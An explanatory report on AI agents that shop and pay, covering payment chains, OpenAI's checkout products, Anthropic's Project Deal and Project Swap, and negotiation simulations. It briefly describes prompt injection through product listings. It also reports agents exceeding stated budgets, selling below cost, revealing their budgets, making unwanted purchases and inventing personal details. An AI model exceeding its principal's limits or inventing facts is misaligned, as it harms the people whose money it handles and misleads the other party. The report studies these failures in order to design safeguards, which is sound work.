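# AI Agents That Buy, Sell and Pay: What Marketplace Experiments Show and What Safeguards They Call For

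## What does it mean to give an AI agent a wallet?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending offers or placing orders. Since 2025, several companies have let agents search for goods, compare prices, fill a basket and, in some products, pay. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for, whose money is at stake. Payment access means any arrangement that lets an agent cause money to move, from filling in an order form for a person to confirm to holding funds of its own. Companies use the word "wallet" for products at both ends of that range.

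### How an agent makes a purchase

Suppose a woman asks her agent for wireless headphones under $150. The language model at the centre of the agent takes in text (often images too) and produces text, so it needs a program around it to open a shop's page or charge a card. The program gives the model a list of tools, such as a web search, a browser and a checkout function. When the model requests a tool in the agreed format, the program runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model might request a search, read twenty listings, request the page for one of them, and then request that the item be added to the basket. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or the program stops it.

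The model receives instructions along with these results. Some are standing rules from the developer, which the principal may never see, and others come from the principal's request. The model retains nothing between calls, so the program resends the conversation each time, often with saved notes such as a delivery address or a dislike of earbuds. All of this arrives as text, as do the seller's product descriptions, so the model can treat a sentence that someone plants in a listing as an instruction. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

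The payment happens outside the model, in a chain of firms much older than AI agents. The woman is the cardholder, and the bank that gave her the card is the issuing bank. The shop is the merchant. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between banks and sets the rules, and a payment processor such as Stripe or Adyen connects the merchant to the network.

When the order goes in at $139, the processor sends the card details and the amount to the network, which passes them to the issuing bank. That bank checks the account, looks for signs of fraud, and approves or declines, usually within seconds. An approval reserves the money without moving it. The merchant then ships the headphones and claims the payment. In the last step, called settlement, the issuing bank pays the merchant's bank, less fees, generally a day or more later.

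In newer arrangements, the card network issues a payment token, a substitute number that works only under set conditions, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card details. The tokens for OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet have their own card number, security code and expiry date, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. After the user approves a payment, the merchant must still confirm the order, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases*.

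Nobody in this chain compares the headphones with what she asked for. The issuing bank can judge whether the card is genuine and the amount plausible, but it does not know that she wanted over-ear headphones and the agent bought earbuds. This is an authorised but unwanted purchase, in which the agent had permission to pay but bought something that does not match the request. Fraud checks built to catch stolen cards are poorly suited to stopping such purchases.

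### Four degrees of payment access

Products differ in who takes the last step before the order reaches the processor. There are four main arrangements.

1. The agent recommends and a person pays. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*, compared ChatGPT's early shopping feature to a Google search: it returned suggestions with links, and the user completed the purchase on the merchant's own site.
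2. The agent prepares the checkout and a person approves. Under this rule of per-purchase approval, no payment goes out until the principal has confirmed that particular order.
3. The agent buys within a standing mandate. A mandate is a recorded instruction that states what the agent may buy and within which limits, for example up to $60 a week on groceries from two named shops. The principal sets it once and need not see each order.
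4. The agent holds funds or keys itself. The funds may be a prepaid balance. The keys are the cryptographic secrets that authorise transfers from a cryptocurrency account.

MoonPay, a cryptocurrency payments company, sells something close to the last of these. Users add its PayBox tool to Claude or ChatGPT, deposit money from a bank account or in cryptocurrency, and tell the agent in plain English what to buy. In July, Fortune (2026) described the agent as in effect carrying a purse of money. The agent can spend that money only at merchants that have made their shops usable by agents.

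Risk rises unevenly down the list. Moving from recommendation to an approved checkout takes little control away from the principal, provided she reads what she approves. A standing mandate is a bigger change because the only person who knows what she wanted is absent when the agent pays. Her protection then depends on the limits she set and the software that enforces them. A hard limit is a spending rule enforced by software outside the model, so the model cannot exceed it by mistake or because someone persuades it to. An agent with its own funds can lose the whole balance, but a $50 balance may well be safer than a loose mandate on a card with a $10,000 credit line.

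The payment method matters as well. A cardholder can dispute a payment with the issuing bank, which can take the money back from the merchant's side through the network, a reversal called a chargeback. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, said Visa would judge disputes over agents' purchases by essentially its usual questions, which are whether the consumer really intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Intention is harder to establish when software placed the order, but a procedure exists and the cardholder knows whom to call.

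A stablecoin transfer usually offers no such procedure. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, most often one US dollar. Whoever holds the key to an account can sign a transfer, and once the computers that keep the shared ledger have confirmed it, no bank can reverse it. The payer gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. Some issuers can freeze tokens, which may help the police after a theft, but a buyer who has received the wrong headphones cannot count on it. Six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, seem to have had such differences in mind when they published principles for agent purchases in September 2026. They warned that some providers might favour payment methods with weaker safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

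### Why people delegate, and what can go wrong

A buyer's reservation price is the most she will pay, and a seller's is the least he will accept. If she would pay $100 for a used bicycle and he would take $60, the $40 difference is the surplus they can divide. A price of $80 gives each $20, while a price of $95 gives him $35 and her $5. If his reservation price is above hers, no price suits both. The split of the surplus is a natural measure of how well an agent bargains, both in simulations and in trials such as Anthropic's Project Deal, where agents traded employees' real belongings.

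Before the buyer and seller can divide the $40, they have to find each other. Suppose searching and haggling would take the buyer an evening that she values at $25. At a price of $80 she would gain $20 but give up $25, so she does not bother, and the bicycle goes unsold. Economists call these expenses transaction costs. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that they explain much of how firms and markets are organised.

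Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, apply Coase's argument to AI agents. Transaction costs are the costs of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. Most of this is human labour, which agents could do at very low cost. An agent can collect quotes from many sellers in parallel. It can also bargain for months, because it uses computing power rather than a person's time; one of their examples is an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027. They expect people to delegate when the agent decides better than they would, and also when it decides about as well or even somewhat worse but saves them a lot of effort. They also expect people to attempt purchases, like the bicycle, that were not worth the trouble before.

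This is economic reasoning, not a measurement of what shopping agents achieve. Shahidi and colleagues also doubt that buyers will keep all the savings. Many economists expected the internet to wipe out price differences between sellers because it made comparison so easy, but it largely didn't. Sellers may respond to more skilled shoppers by making prices more confusing. Crowding is also a problem, because if sending an offer takes no effort, everyone sends hundreds and somebody has to read them.

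The case for delegation assumes that the agent knows what the principal wants, which it often cannot, because she has not said and perhaps could not. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. The seller wants a high price and a quick sale, so her agent needs to know only how she trades one against the other. The buyer cares about the commute, schools, layout, street and dozens of other things, and small errors in describing these preferences can together lead the agent to choose the wrong house. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to delegate sooner where preferences are simple. By that test, reordering paper towels looks like a good candidate for delegation, unlike choosing a present for a friend.

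The model may misinterpret even a clear request, or fill a gap in it with something made up. A well-designed agent would stop and ask when it is unsure, but an agent that asks about everything doesn't save the user the effort it was meant to save. Shahidi and colleagues treat deciding when to act and when to defer as a design problem in its own right.

Other agents know the user's wishes in full but act on someone else's. Shahidi and colleagues call an agent that a marketplace supplies to its own customers a "bowling-shoe" agent, after the shoes that bowling alleys rent out, and contrast it with one that the user brings along. The marketplace has reason to steer its customers' choices. LaMontagne warns in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* that its agent might never show a rival's product, even a better one, and that most users would not notice and would still find the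 agent helpful. Users can reduce this conflict of interest by bringing their own agent, but few will build one themselves, and whoever supplies it has interests too.

The bicycle gives a rough idea of how often an agent can err before its principal would do better without it, assuming the agent costs nothing to run and always pays $80. Each right purchase gains her $20. If a wrong one brings a bicycle worth only $50 to her, she loses $30, and she still comes out ahead on average as long as the agent errs in fewer than two purchases out of five. If the wrong purchase is a scam, and she has paid by a transfer that nobody will reverse, she loses the full $80 and the limit falls to one in five. If a right purchase gains her only $2 and a wrong one still loses her $80, the limit is about one in forty. Everyday shopping is probably more like this last case, because the gain on a routine order is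 small and the whole price is at stake.

### From Instant Checkout to ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI has tried two ways of letting people buy through ChatGPT. The first, Instant Checkout, launched in the United States on 29 September 2025. Users pressed a "Buy" button in the chat and confirmed the order, shipping and payment there. The feature began with sellers on the marketplace Etsy, and OpenAI said that more than a million merchants on Shopify, whose software runs online shops, would follow soon. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe developed the underlying standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, together. Users paid merchants real money, and the retailers handled delivery and returns themselves, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026).

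On 3 March 2026 Shopify's president said that only around a dozen of the platform's merchants, not the expected million, were selling through AI tools, including ChatGPT, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. OpenAI removed Instant Checkout the next day, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. OpenAI said the first version had not been flexible enough, as quoted in The Keyword. Fortune reported that retailers complained about OpenAI's 4% charge on each sale. OpenAI turned instead to retailers' own apps inside ChatGPT, which send shoppers to the retailer's website, Mishra (2026) reported. Because so few shops took part, the episode is weak evidence on whether shoppers wanted to buy this way.

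In June 2026 OpenAI and Visa announced a partnership that would let agents pay, in principle, at any of the more than 175 million merchant locations that accept Visa, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Users would set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, while Visa handled fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*. The companies gave no launch date or price. Forestell predicted that after a user had approved a thousand purchases, the agent would ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" A user who says yes has moved from per-purchase approval to a standing mandate, possibly without much thought.

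ChatGPT Wallet followed on 13 November 2026, with American Express and Mastercard as partners alongside Visa. Despite the name, it gives an agent the same payment access as Instant Checkout did, since the user must still approve every purchase, now with a security check such as a fingerprint. It changes where the agent can shop, because the tokens work in merchants' existing checkouts and shops don't have to install a new payment system. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) adds that websites must take care not to block agents by accident.

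The first release of ChatGPT Wallet is open only to adult US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro and works only in conversations with "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex*. OpenAI takes no cut of the transactions for now. It plans to let users authorise purchases in advance by amount, category or time period, which would be a standing mandate.

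### How many people would let an agent pay?

Few consumers would let an AI agent buy things for them, according to figures from late 2026, and the share depends heavily on what the agent may do without asking. In a report for the 2026 holiday season, the trade publication PYMNTS found that 24% of consumers would let an agent shop and buy for them. Just over half preferred to keep their card outside the AI app, and 14% would let the app store it (*Holiday Retail’s AI Test Starts With Who Gets to Hit Buy*). PYMNTS reported elsewhere that 6% would let an agent make a purchase on its own, while more than half would let one search and compare (*Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales*).

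The 24% and 6% figures need not conflict. Respondents may have assumed that an agent that shops and buys for them would show them the basket first, while an agent that buys on its own would not. If so, roughly a quarter of consumers accept an agent that checks out after they approve the purchase, and very few accept a mandate to buy without that approval. This is a guess about how respondents read the questions, and the figures do not show that anyone changed their mind between the two surveys.

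The fraud prevention company SEON surveyed 2,026 US adults online in October 2026. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details to complete a purchase they had requested, although 68% used an agent at least weekly for some personal task. Discomfort was much more common among Baby Boomers (65%) than Millennials (34%), according to The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*. SEON has a commercial interest in people worrying about fraud, so the 50% figure should be treated with some caution.

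People's use of these tools is consistent with what they say they would allow. In March 2026 the research firm Forrester asked online adults in the US, the UK and Canada who regularly use answer engines such as ChatGPT what they use them for. *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* reports that completing a purchase was the least common use. Few shops offered the option at the time, so low use partly reflects low supply. SEON also asked what would increase people's trust in agents, and 42% named the ability to reverse mistakes, while 23% said nothing would.

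## What happened when agents traded real goods for their owners?

In December 2025, 69 people let AI agents sell their belongings and spend money for them without asking for approval first. Few consumers say they would allow this. The participants were volunteers from the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so they probably trusted the software more than most people would. Their agents haggled over a snowboard, a lab-grown ruby, a broken bicycle and several hundred other things, and the participants later met to exchange the goods.

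Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which agents traded their owners' real belongings. Economists who study bargaining between agents have mostly used imaginary goods, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent bought something its owner wanted. With real belongings, researchers can check this. In parallel versions of the market, Anthropic also gave some participants a weaker model than others without telling them.

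### How the market worked

Claude first interviewed each volunteer in a chat of less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and for how much, what they hoped to buy and what they would pay, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Anthropic used the answers to write the standing instructions, or system prompt, for each person's agent.

The agents traded in Slack, the company's messaging software. A program picked agents at random and gave each a turn to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Bids had no set format, so the agents bargained in ordinary sentences. Nobody could step in once trading had begun. Agents agreed to prices without asking their owners and could not check with them during a bidding war. Anthropic says in a footnote that it does not think agents should work this way in the real world.

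Each participant had a budget of $100, which the agents never held. Anthropic made every payment after the experiment, giving each participant a gift card for $100 plus the value of what they had sold, minus what they had bought. Someone whose agent sold $40 of goods and bought a $65 bicycle would have received a card for $75. Each agent could commit its owner to a purchase without getting approval each time, so the arrangement was close to a standing mandate.

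### Four copies of the same market

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In Runs B and C, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Opus. Running each design twice gave Anthropic more data and made it less likely that a difference between the designs was due to chance.

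Anthropic could honour only one of the four runs, because the same snowboard might be sold to a different person in each. Run A was the real one. Participants could watch Runs A and B on Slack, but could not tell which one counted or how they differed. After trading ended, they saw their results from all four runs and filled in a survey about them before Anthropic revealed which deals would go ahead.

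Opus represented everyone in the real run, so nobody gave up a belonging at a price that Haiku had negotiated. The comparison between the two models is therefore based on deals that the agents negotiated but Anthropic never carried out.

### What the stronger model was worth

In the real run, the agents struck 186 deals across more than 500 listed items. The deals totaled just over $4,000, or about $22 each. Counting both purchases and sales, the average participant took part in between five and six deals.

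The table gives Anthropic's main estimates of how much difference having Opus instead of Haiku made. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance if the two models were equally good. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
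| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

Anthropic compared each participant's number of deals in Run B with their number in Run C, which removes the advantage of owning nicer things. Two extra deals is a large difference when the average is between five and six.

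Some of that gain may have come at other people's expense, since an Opus agent that gets the snowboard first leaves a Haiku agent without it. The four runs produced 782 deals in total, so the three besides the all-Opus real run averaged about 199 each, slightly more than the real run. These totals don't clearly show that people make more deals when everyone has the better model, but they are weak evidence because one of the other three runs was also all Opus.

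To measure the effects on price, Anthropic compared the same item across runs, using the 161 items that sold at least twice. The effects of about $2.50 were sizable relative to the median price of $12.00 and the mean of $20.05. Over five or six deals, the average participant would have been about $14 worse off with Haiku, not counting losses from missed deals.

Anthropic's favourite example is a folding bike that Celine was selling. It was about ten years old and needed some work, and Rowan wanted a bike of any kind. When Opus represented both of them, Celine's agent suggested about $75. Rowan's agent pointed to the tyres and the latch and offered $55, and they settled on $65. In another run, with Haiku selling for Celine, Rowan got the same bike for $38. Rowan's agent had announced in its first post that it could spend up to $100 on the right bike, which a buyer hoping for a bargain would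 normally not reveal.

The ruby shows more clearly how such gaps arise. Opus asked for $60 and several interested agents bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked for $40 and came down to $35. Both the ruby and bike gaps are much larger than usual, however. The $27 gap on the bike is about ten times the average advantage of an Opus seller.

Anthropic reports that the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. Anthropic estimates that having a weaker buyer accounts for only $2.45 of that $5.55 gap. The rest probably has more to do with which items each group traded than with bargaining.

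Even the careful estimates have a weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges. Participants in the mixed runs were randomly assigned a model, but which deals went through was not random. If Opus were better at finding the one colleague who really wanted a ruby, for example, it would sell the ruby for more even if it haggled no better than Haiku. The participant would still benefit, but the price gap would overstate how much of the advantage came from haggling.

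### A snowboard, some ping-pong balls and a dog

When the participants met to exchange their goods, one discovered that his agent had bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. Anthropic found it a little uncanny that Claude had inferred his taste so accurately, but the purchase, though authorised, was unwanted. The short interviews did not always produce much detail, and the agent apparently had no information about what he already owned. Checking with him before buying would have revealed the duplicate.

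The strangest purchase came after an employee called Mikaela told her agent that it could buy one thing for under $5 as a gift to itself. It offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, which the seller's agent had advertised as "perfectly spherical orbs of possibility". This deal was in the real run, so the seller brought in the balls, and Anthropic keeps them in the office on Claude's behalf. The agent chose the gift, but it was following Mikaela's instruction and stayed within her limit.

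A different problem arose in a third exchange, when an agent invented details about its own life. One employee's agent had offered a free day out with her dog, and another employee's agent replied. At one point the second agent apologised for its slow answer, saying life had been busy since it moved into a new place, where it now had an unusual chair. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The outing went ahead and did no harm, but Anthropic says the episode illustrates the risks of using such a system outside an experiment without further safeguards. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) still described agents as prone to confabulation, meaning invention presented as fact.

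If owners had had to approve each purchase, the snowboard's buyer would have rejected it at a glance, but Mikaela would presumably have approved the ping-pong balls, since she had asked for something like them. The invented house move would have gone unnoticed unless somebody read the whole conversation, because the agreement itself was fine. An invented excuse for a late reply is harmless, but an agent that invented details while selling a used car could cause a dispute over what the seller had promised.

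### Did the losers notice?

Anthropic concluded that participants with Haiku got worse deals and did not seem to notice, but the experiment does not establish this. The full headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* also includes the claim that the losers don't even notice. The claim would be important if true, because people who cannot tell that their agent is costing them money have no reason to replace it.

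Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning balanced. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. But fairness ratings are a poor guide to whether somebody lost out. A price of $38 for an old bike with a faulty latch may seem fair to everyone involved, and look disappointing only when compared with $65. An average near 4 can also hide some deals that seemed unfair to the buyer and others that seemed unfair to the seller.

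Participants also rated their satisfaction with each deal on a seven-point scale. Those represented by Opus were 0.217 points more satisfied, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.378). The true difference could plausibly be zero, but it could also be more than half a point in Opus's favour.

The most direct evidence comes from participants' rankings of their four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 ranked their Haiku run higher. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time (p = 0.345).

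So the ranking doesn't establish whether people preferred their Opus results or were indifferent. Of the 28 participants, 17 chose Opus, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 78%. That range includes both a slight preference for Haiku and a strong one for Opus. At least 20 would have had to choose Opus for the result to be statistically significant. Even if 70% of people really do prefer what Opus gets them, an experiment with 28 participants would fail to detect this about half the time.

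More participants would help, but asking them which bundle they liked best is also a problem. Someone may prefer the Haiku bundle because it includes a book they wanted, even if they can see that they paid $3 too much for it. Participants also didn't know that the models differed, so they had no reason to look for signs of a weaker one. A better test would be to tell participants that some of them had a weaker agent and ask them to guess which results came from it.

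In an ordinary market, people plausibly wouldn't notice that a weaker agent had got them a worse deal, although Project Deal did not test this. Its participants saw all four results side by side, which sellers ordinarily can't do, so a seller who accepts $38 doesn't find out that a better agent would have brought her $65.

Better agents may also cost more. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* quotes Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who warned in the Financial Times that agents could reinforce existing advantages if the best ones go first to the well-off. She also argued that agents could help people who never had the time or money to hire a negotiator.

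Most participants were broadly satisfied with how their agents had represented them and said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service. Anthropic had given them $100 to spend, which no doubt made their responses more favorable. Eight of the 69 participants never started the survey, and another nine did not finish it.

### Asking the agent to haggle hard

Some participants had firm views on tactics. Mark wanted his coworkers to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", while Brian told his agent to start with very low offers. Anthropic had Claude read all the interview transcripts and judge who had asked for aggressive bargaining, then checked whether those people did better.

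Aggressive negotiators apparently did no better than others. Aggressive sellers' items were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). The items that sold fetched roughly $6 more, but aggressive sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was not significant (p = 0.275). Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.778).

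An instruction can evidently change how an agent talks without changing the price it gets. Rowan asked his agent to play an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it stayed in character throughout, tipping its hat and wiping away tears over the folding bike.

This is weaker evidence than the comparison of models, because participants chose their own instructions instead of being assigned them at random. People who tell an agent to make low offers may also own different things or want them more. Anthropic also adjusts for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set, which is right if those sellers owned better things. But the asking price is part of a seller's instructions, so if aggressive sellers asked more for similar things and got it, their instructions did matter, through the price they set rather than the tone they requested. Anthropic notes that its result is also somewhat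 at odds with work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that the way people prompt their agents affects performance.

### A second market, for books

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Project Swap*, a larger and more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought in a book they wanted to give away. After a short chat about what the employee liked to read, a Claude agent tried to swap the book for something better on an open trading floor. Participants exchanged books for books, so there were no prices to compare. There were 201 participants, according to Clubic.

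The sequel is most useful for understanding the problem behind the duplicate snowboard, which is that agents knew too little about their owners. Each participant ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the one their agent had formed from a chat of about five minutes. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% expected by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agent still preferred the wrong book in about four pairs out of ten. The agents traded well, and Anthropic attributes the market's shortcomings mostly to the agents' limited knowledge of their owners.

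Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. This time it set the agents' instructions itself, which addresses the main weakness of the earlier result on aggressive bargaining. It told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also try to ensure that everyone went home with a book. Clubic reports that the cooperative agents accepted a book they had ranked lower twice as often as the ruthless ones. Even so, ruthlessness raised agents' results on Anthropic's score by only 0.02 points, while using Opus instead of Haiku raised them by 0.12.

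Both experiments found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. The size of the second result should be treated with caution, though, because the score used Claude's ranking of the books. An agent could score well and still get a book its principal did not want to read. An average swap from a lower-ranked book to a higher-ranked one would be a real improvement only about 61% of the time. A stronger model may be better at getting highly ranked books, but that is less useful if the ranking does not match its principal's taste.

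### Friendly colleagues and small stakes

Project Swap is a partial replication by the same company with the same kind of participant. Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026) cautions that Project Deal was a controlled experiment with one specific group of employees and does not show that AI is the better negotiator in every situation. The narrow group is a serious limitation because the participants chose to take part and worked for the company whose product was being tested, and some of them wanted above all to be pleasant to colleagues they would see the next day.

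Very little money was at stake, and most of it was Anthropic's. Someone who lost $10 of a free $100 on a bad purchase probably wouldn't mind much. People spending their own wages may be less forgiving, and may also give their agents much more careful instructions.

The market also had no dishonest traders. Everyone knew who the sellers were, and participants exchanged the goods in person. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and it warns that agents dealing with companies could meet sellers who design their offers to catch an agent's attention or who use prompt injection. Claude also ran the agents on both sides of every deal, so the results are little guide to how Opus would fare against another company's model or a person who has learned to exploit it.

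The agents may have done worse because they were banned from consulting anyone. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compared how several models did in seven negotiation games with and without a user to consult. Agents earned 13.7% more on average with a user who gave them real input. Consulting the user only at the start, which is roughly what happened in Project Deal's interviews, produced about half of that gain. A user who was present but contributed nothing made no difference.

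Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal, improved the most, by 19.0%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, which was not statistically significant. If weaker models generally benefit more from talking to their users, some of the gap between Opus and Haiku might close once people can answer an agent's questions during a negotiation. Nobody has yet tested this with real goods. Clubic, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms when an agent should go back to its user during a negotiation.

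## How do agents bargain, and what decides who gets the better price?

Project Deal found that a stronger model got better prices, while telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. But its market consisted of 69 colleagues trading mostly cheap belongings. Other researchers have simulated thousands of negotiations between agents, with no real purchases or payments. These simulations are less realistic, but the researchers knew exactly what each side could afford, so they could work out how good a deal each agent might have got.

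### From opening offer to agreement or deadlock

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had pairs of agents haggle over goods such as a Toyota Camry with a list price of $26,995. Both agents knew the list price and the car's features, but only the seller's agent knew that the car cost the dealer an estimated $21,596, and only the buyer's agent knew its budget. If the budget were about $24,300, any price between the dealer's cost and the budget would suit both sides, and they would have a surplus of about $2,700 to divide, but neither agent would know that.

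The buyer's agent writes first, greeting the seller and perhaps offering $22,000. The seller's agent praises the gearbox and asks for $26,500. Each then makes concessions, which give the other information. For example, a seller that drops $1,500 in one message suggests it can drop further. No formula sets these offers, so a friendly or indignant sentence from one agent can change the other's next offer.

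The seller's agent may ask how much the buyer can spend. If the buyer's agent answers truthfully, the seller has little reason to go below $24,300 and gets almost all of the surplus. Most people buying a car would dodge the question, but language models often answer it, perhaps because developers train them to be helpful.

The negotiation ends when the buyer accepts or walks away. The buyer should walk away if its budget is only $17,000, because no price then suits both sides. Some agents instead keep asking for a discount until the software stops them, which Zhu and colleagues call a deadlock.

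### How to score a negotiation

The simplest way to score a bargaining agent is by the price it gets. Zhu and colleagues measure the discount as a share of the list price, so a Camry sold for $23,000 gives the buyer a 14.8% discount. Researchers also report the agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal, because a seller that refuses every discount scores well on price but may sell nothing.

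Another measure is each side's share of the surplus. At $23,000, our buyer keeps about $1,300 of the $2,700 and the dealer gets the rest, so the buyer got slightly less than half despite a discount that sounds large. These shares are hard to calculate outside an experiment because people seldom reveal their reservation prices.

### Strong models gained most as sellers

Zhu and colleagues collected 100 real products (cars, electronics and real estate) with their retail prices. Dealers don't usually publish their costs, so OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated them. The experiment used 50 of the products and nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with five budgets per product.

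| Budget | How it was set | For the Camry |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.2 times the list price | $32,394 |
| Retail | The list price | $26,995 |
| Mid | Halfway between list price and cost | $24,296 |
| Wholesale | The seller's cost | $21,596 |
| Low | 0.8 times the seller's cost | $17,277 |

The low budget tests whether agents can refuse a deal, since any deal would break either the buyer's or the seller's limit. After each round, GPT-4o extracted the current price and judged whether the buyer had accepted. It may have misread some conversations, and such errors would matter most for failures that occur in only 1% or 2% of negotiations.

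OpenAI's o3 was the best bargainer overall, with GPT-4.1 and o4-mini close behind and GPT-3.5 last. But o3 closed relatively few deals as a seller. GPT-4.1 earned the most in total, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5, because it got good prices and reached agreement in a good share of its negotiations. Bargaining strength closely followed general ability, as measured by scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (correlation 0.93). Larger Qwen models also did better than smaller ones as both buyers and sellers.

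The seller's model affected the discount far more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the best and worst buyers differed by 2.6 percentage points in the discount they got. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the choice of seller model changed the discount by 14.9 points.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much money a weak agent loses, using DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and comparing 39 cases that every pairing had completed. When R1 played both sides, the average discount was 6.1%. GPT-3.5 got a discount of only 3.0% when it bought from R1, and gave a discount of 17.4% when it sold to R1. Average payments rose by about 2% when GPT-3.5 or the smaller Qwen model was the buyer. They fell by 14% when GPT-3.5 was the seller, and by around 7% when the Qwen models were.

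The 2% figure probably understates how badly weak buyers did. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so real estate dominates the figure, and GPT-3.5's average discount was half of R1's. The 14% figure understates the harm to sellers because it measures the fall in the price they received, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as lost profit. If these average discounts applied to the Camry, the dealer's margin would drop from about $3,750 to about $715, a loss of roughly 80%.

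### Broken budgets, inflated prices and endless haggling

The buyer was told never to exceed the budget, and the seller was told not to sell below cost. Every model broke both rules at least occasionally.

| Model | Bought over budget (% of negotiations) | Sold below cost (% of negotiations) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
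| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |

No model exceeded a budget that was at or above the list price, so all of the overspending came from the three lower budgets. For those budgets alone, the overspending rate would be nearly 20% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 10% for GPT-3.5. Sellers were also most likely to sell below cost when the buyer had the lowest budget. At that budget, Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost 18.5% of negotiations.

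Agents that bargained well did not always follow instructions. The best bargainer, o3, overspent more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. Zhu and colleagues found that better bargainers had fewer failures overall, but the correlation (−0.67) covers only six models and could easily be due to chance.

In this experiment, the budget was only stated in the prompt. A hard spending limit would have blocked the purchases that exceeded it, but would not have prevented the second failure, paying more than the list price. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen models sometimes did this when their budget allowed it. Typically, the seller asked about the budget early, the buyer revealed it, and the seller quoted a price near it. The buyer then accepted without mentioning the lower list price.

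Zhu and colleagues say they told buyers not to reveal the budget unless necessary. However, the full buyer prompt in their appendix contains only a more general instruction not to reveal internal thoughts or strategy. The overpayments are therefore good evidence that these models volunteer damaging information, but weaker evidence that they ignore an instruction to keep it secret.

The third failure was deadlock. It was most common when weaker models had low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, which kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its final price. Zhu and colleagues stopped these conversations after 30 rounds. A deadlocked buyer wastes computing time and, if other sellers are available, loses the chance to buy from them.

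The last failure was that buyers with generous budgets tended to accept the first price within their budget, although their instructions were to get the lowest price possible. The gap between the largest and smallest average discounts across budget levels was nearly nine percentage points. Some of that gap comes from the experiment's design, because a Camry buyer who stays within the mid budget must get at least 10% off the list price, while a buyer with a larger budget can accept a smaller discount. Comparing the retail and high budgets would be a cleaner test, since both allow any price up to the list price.

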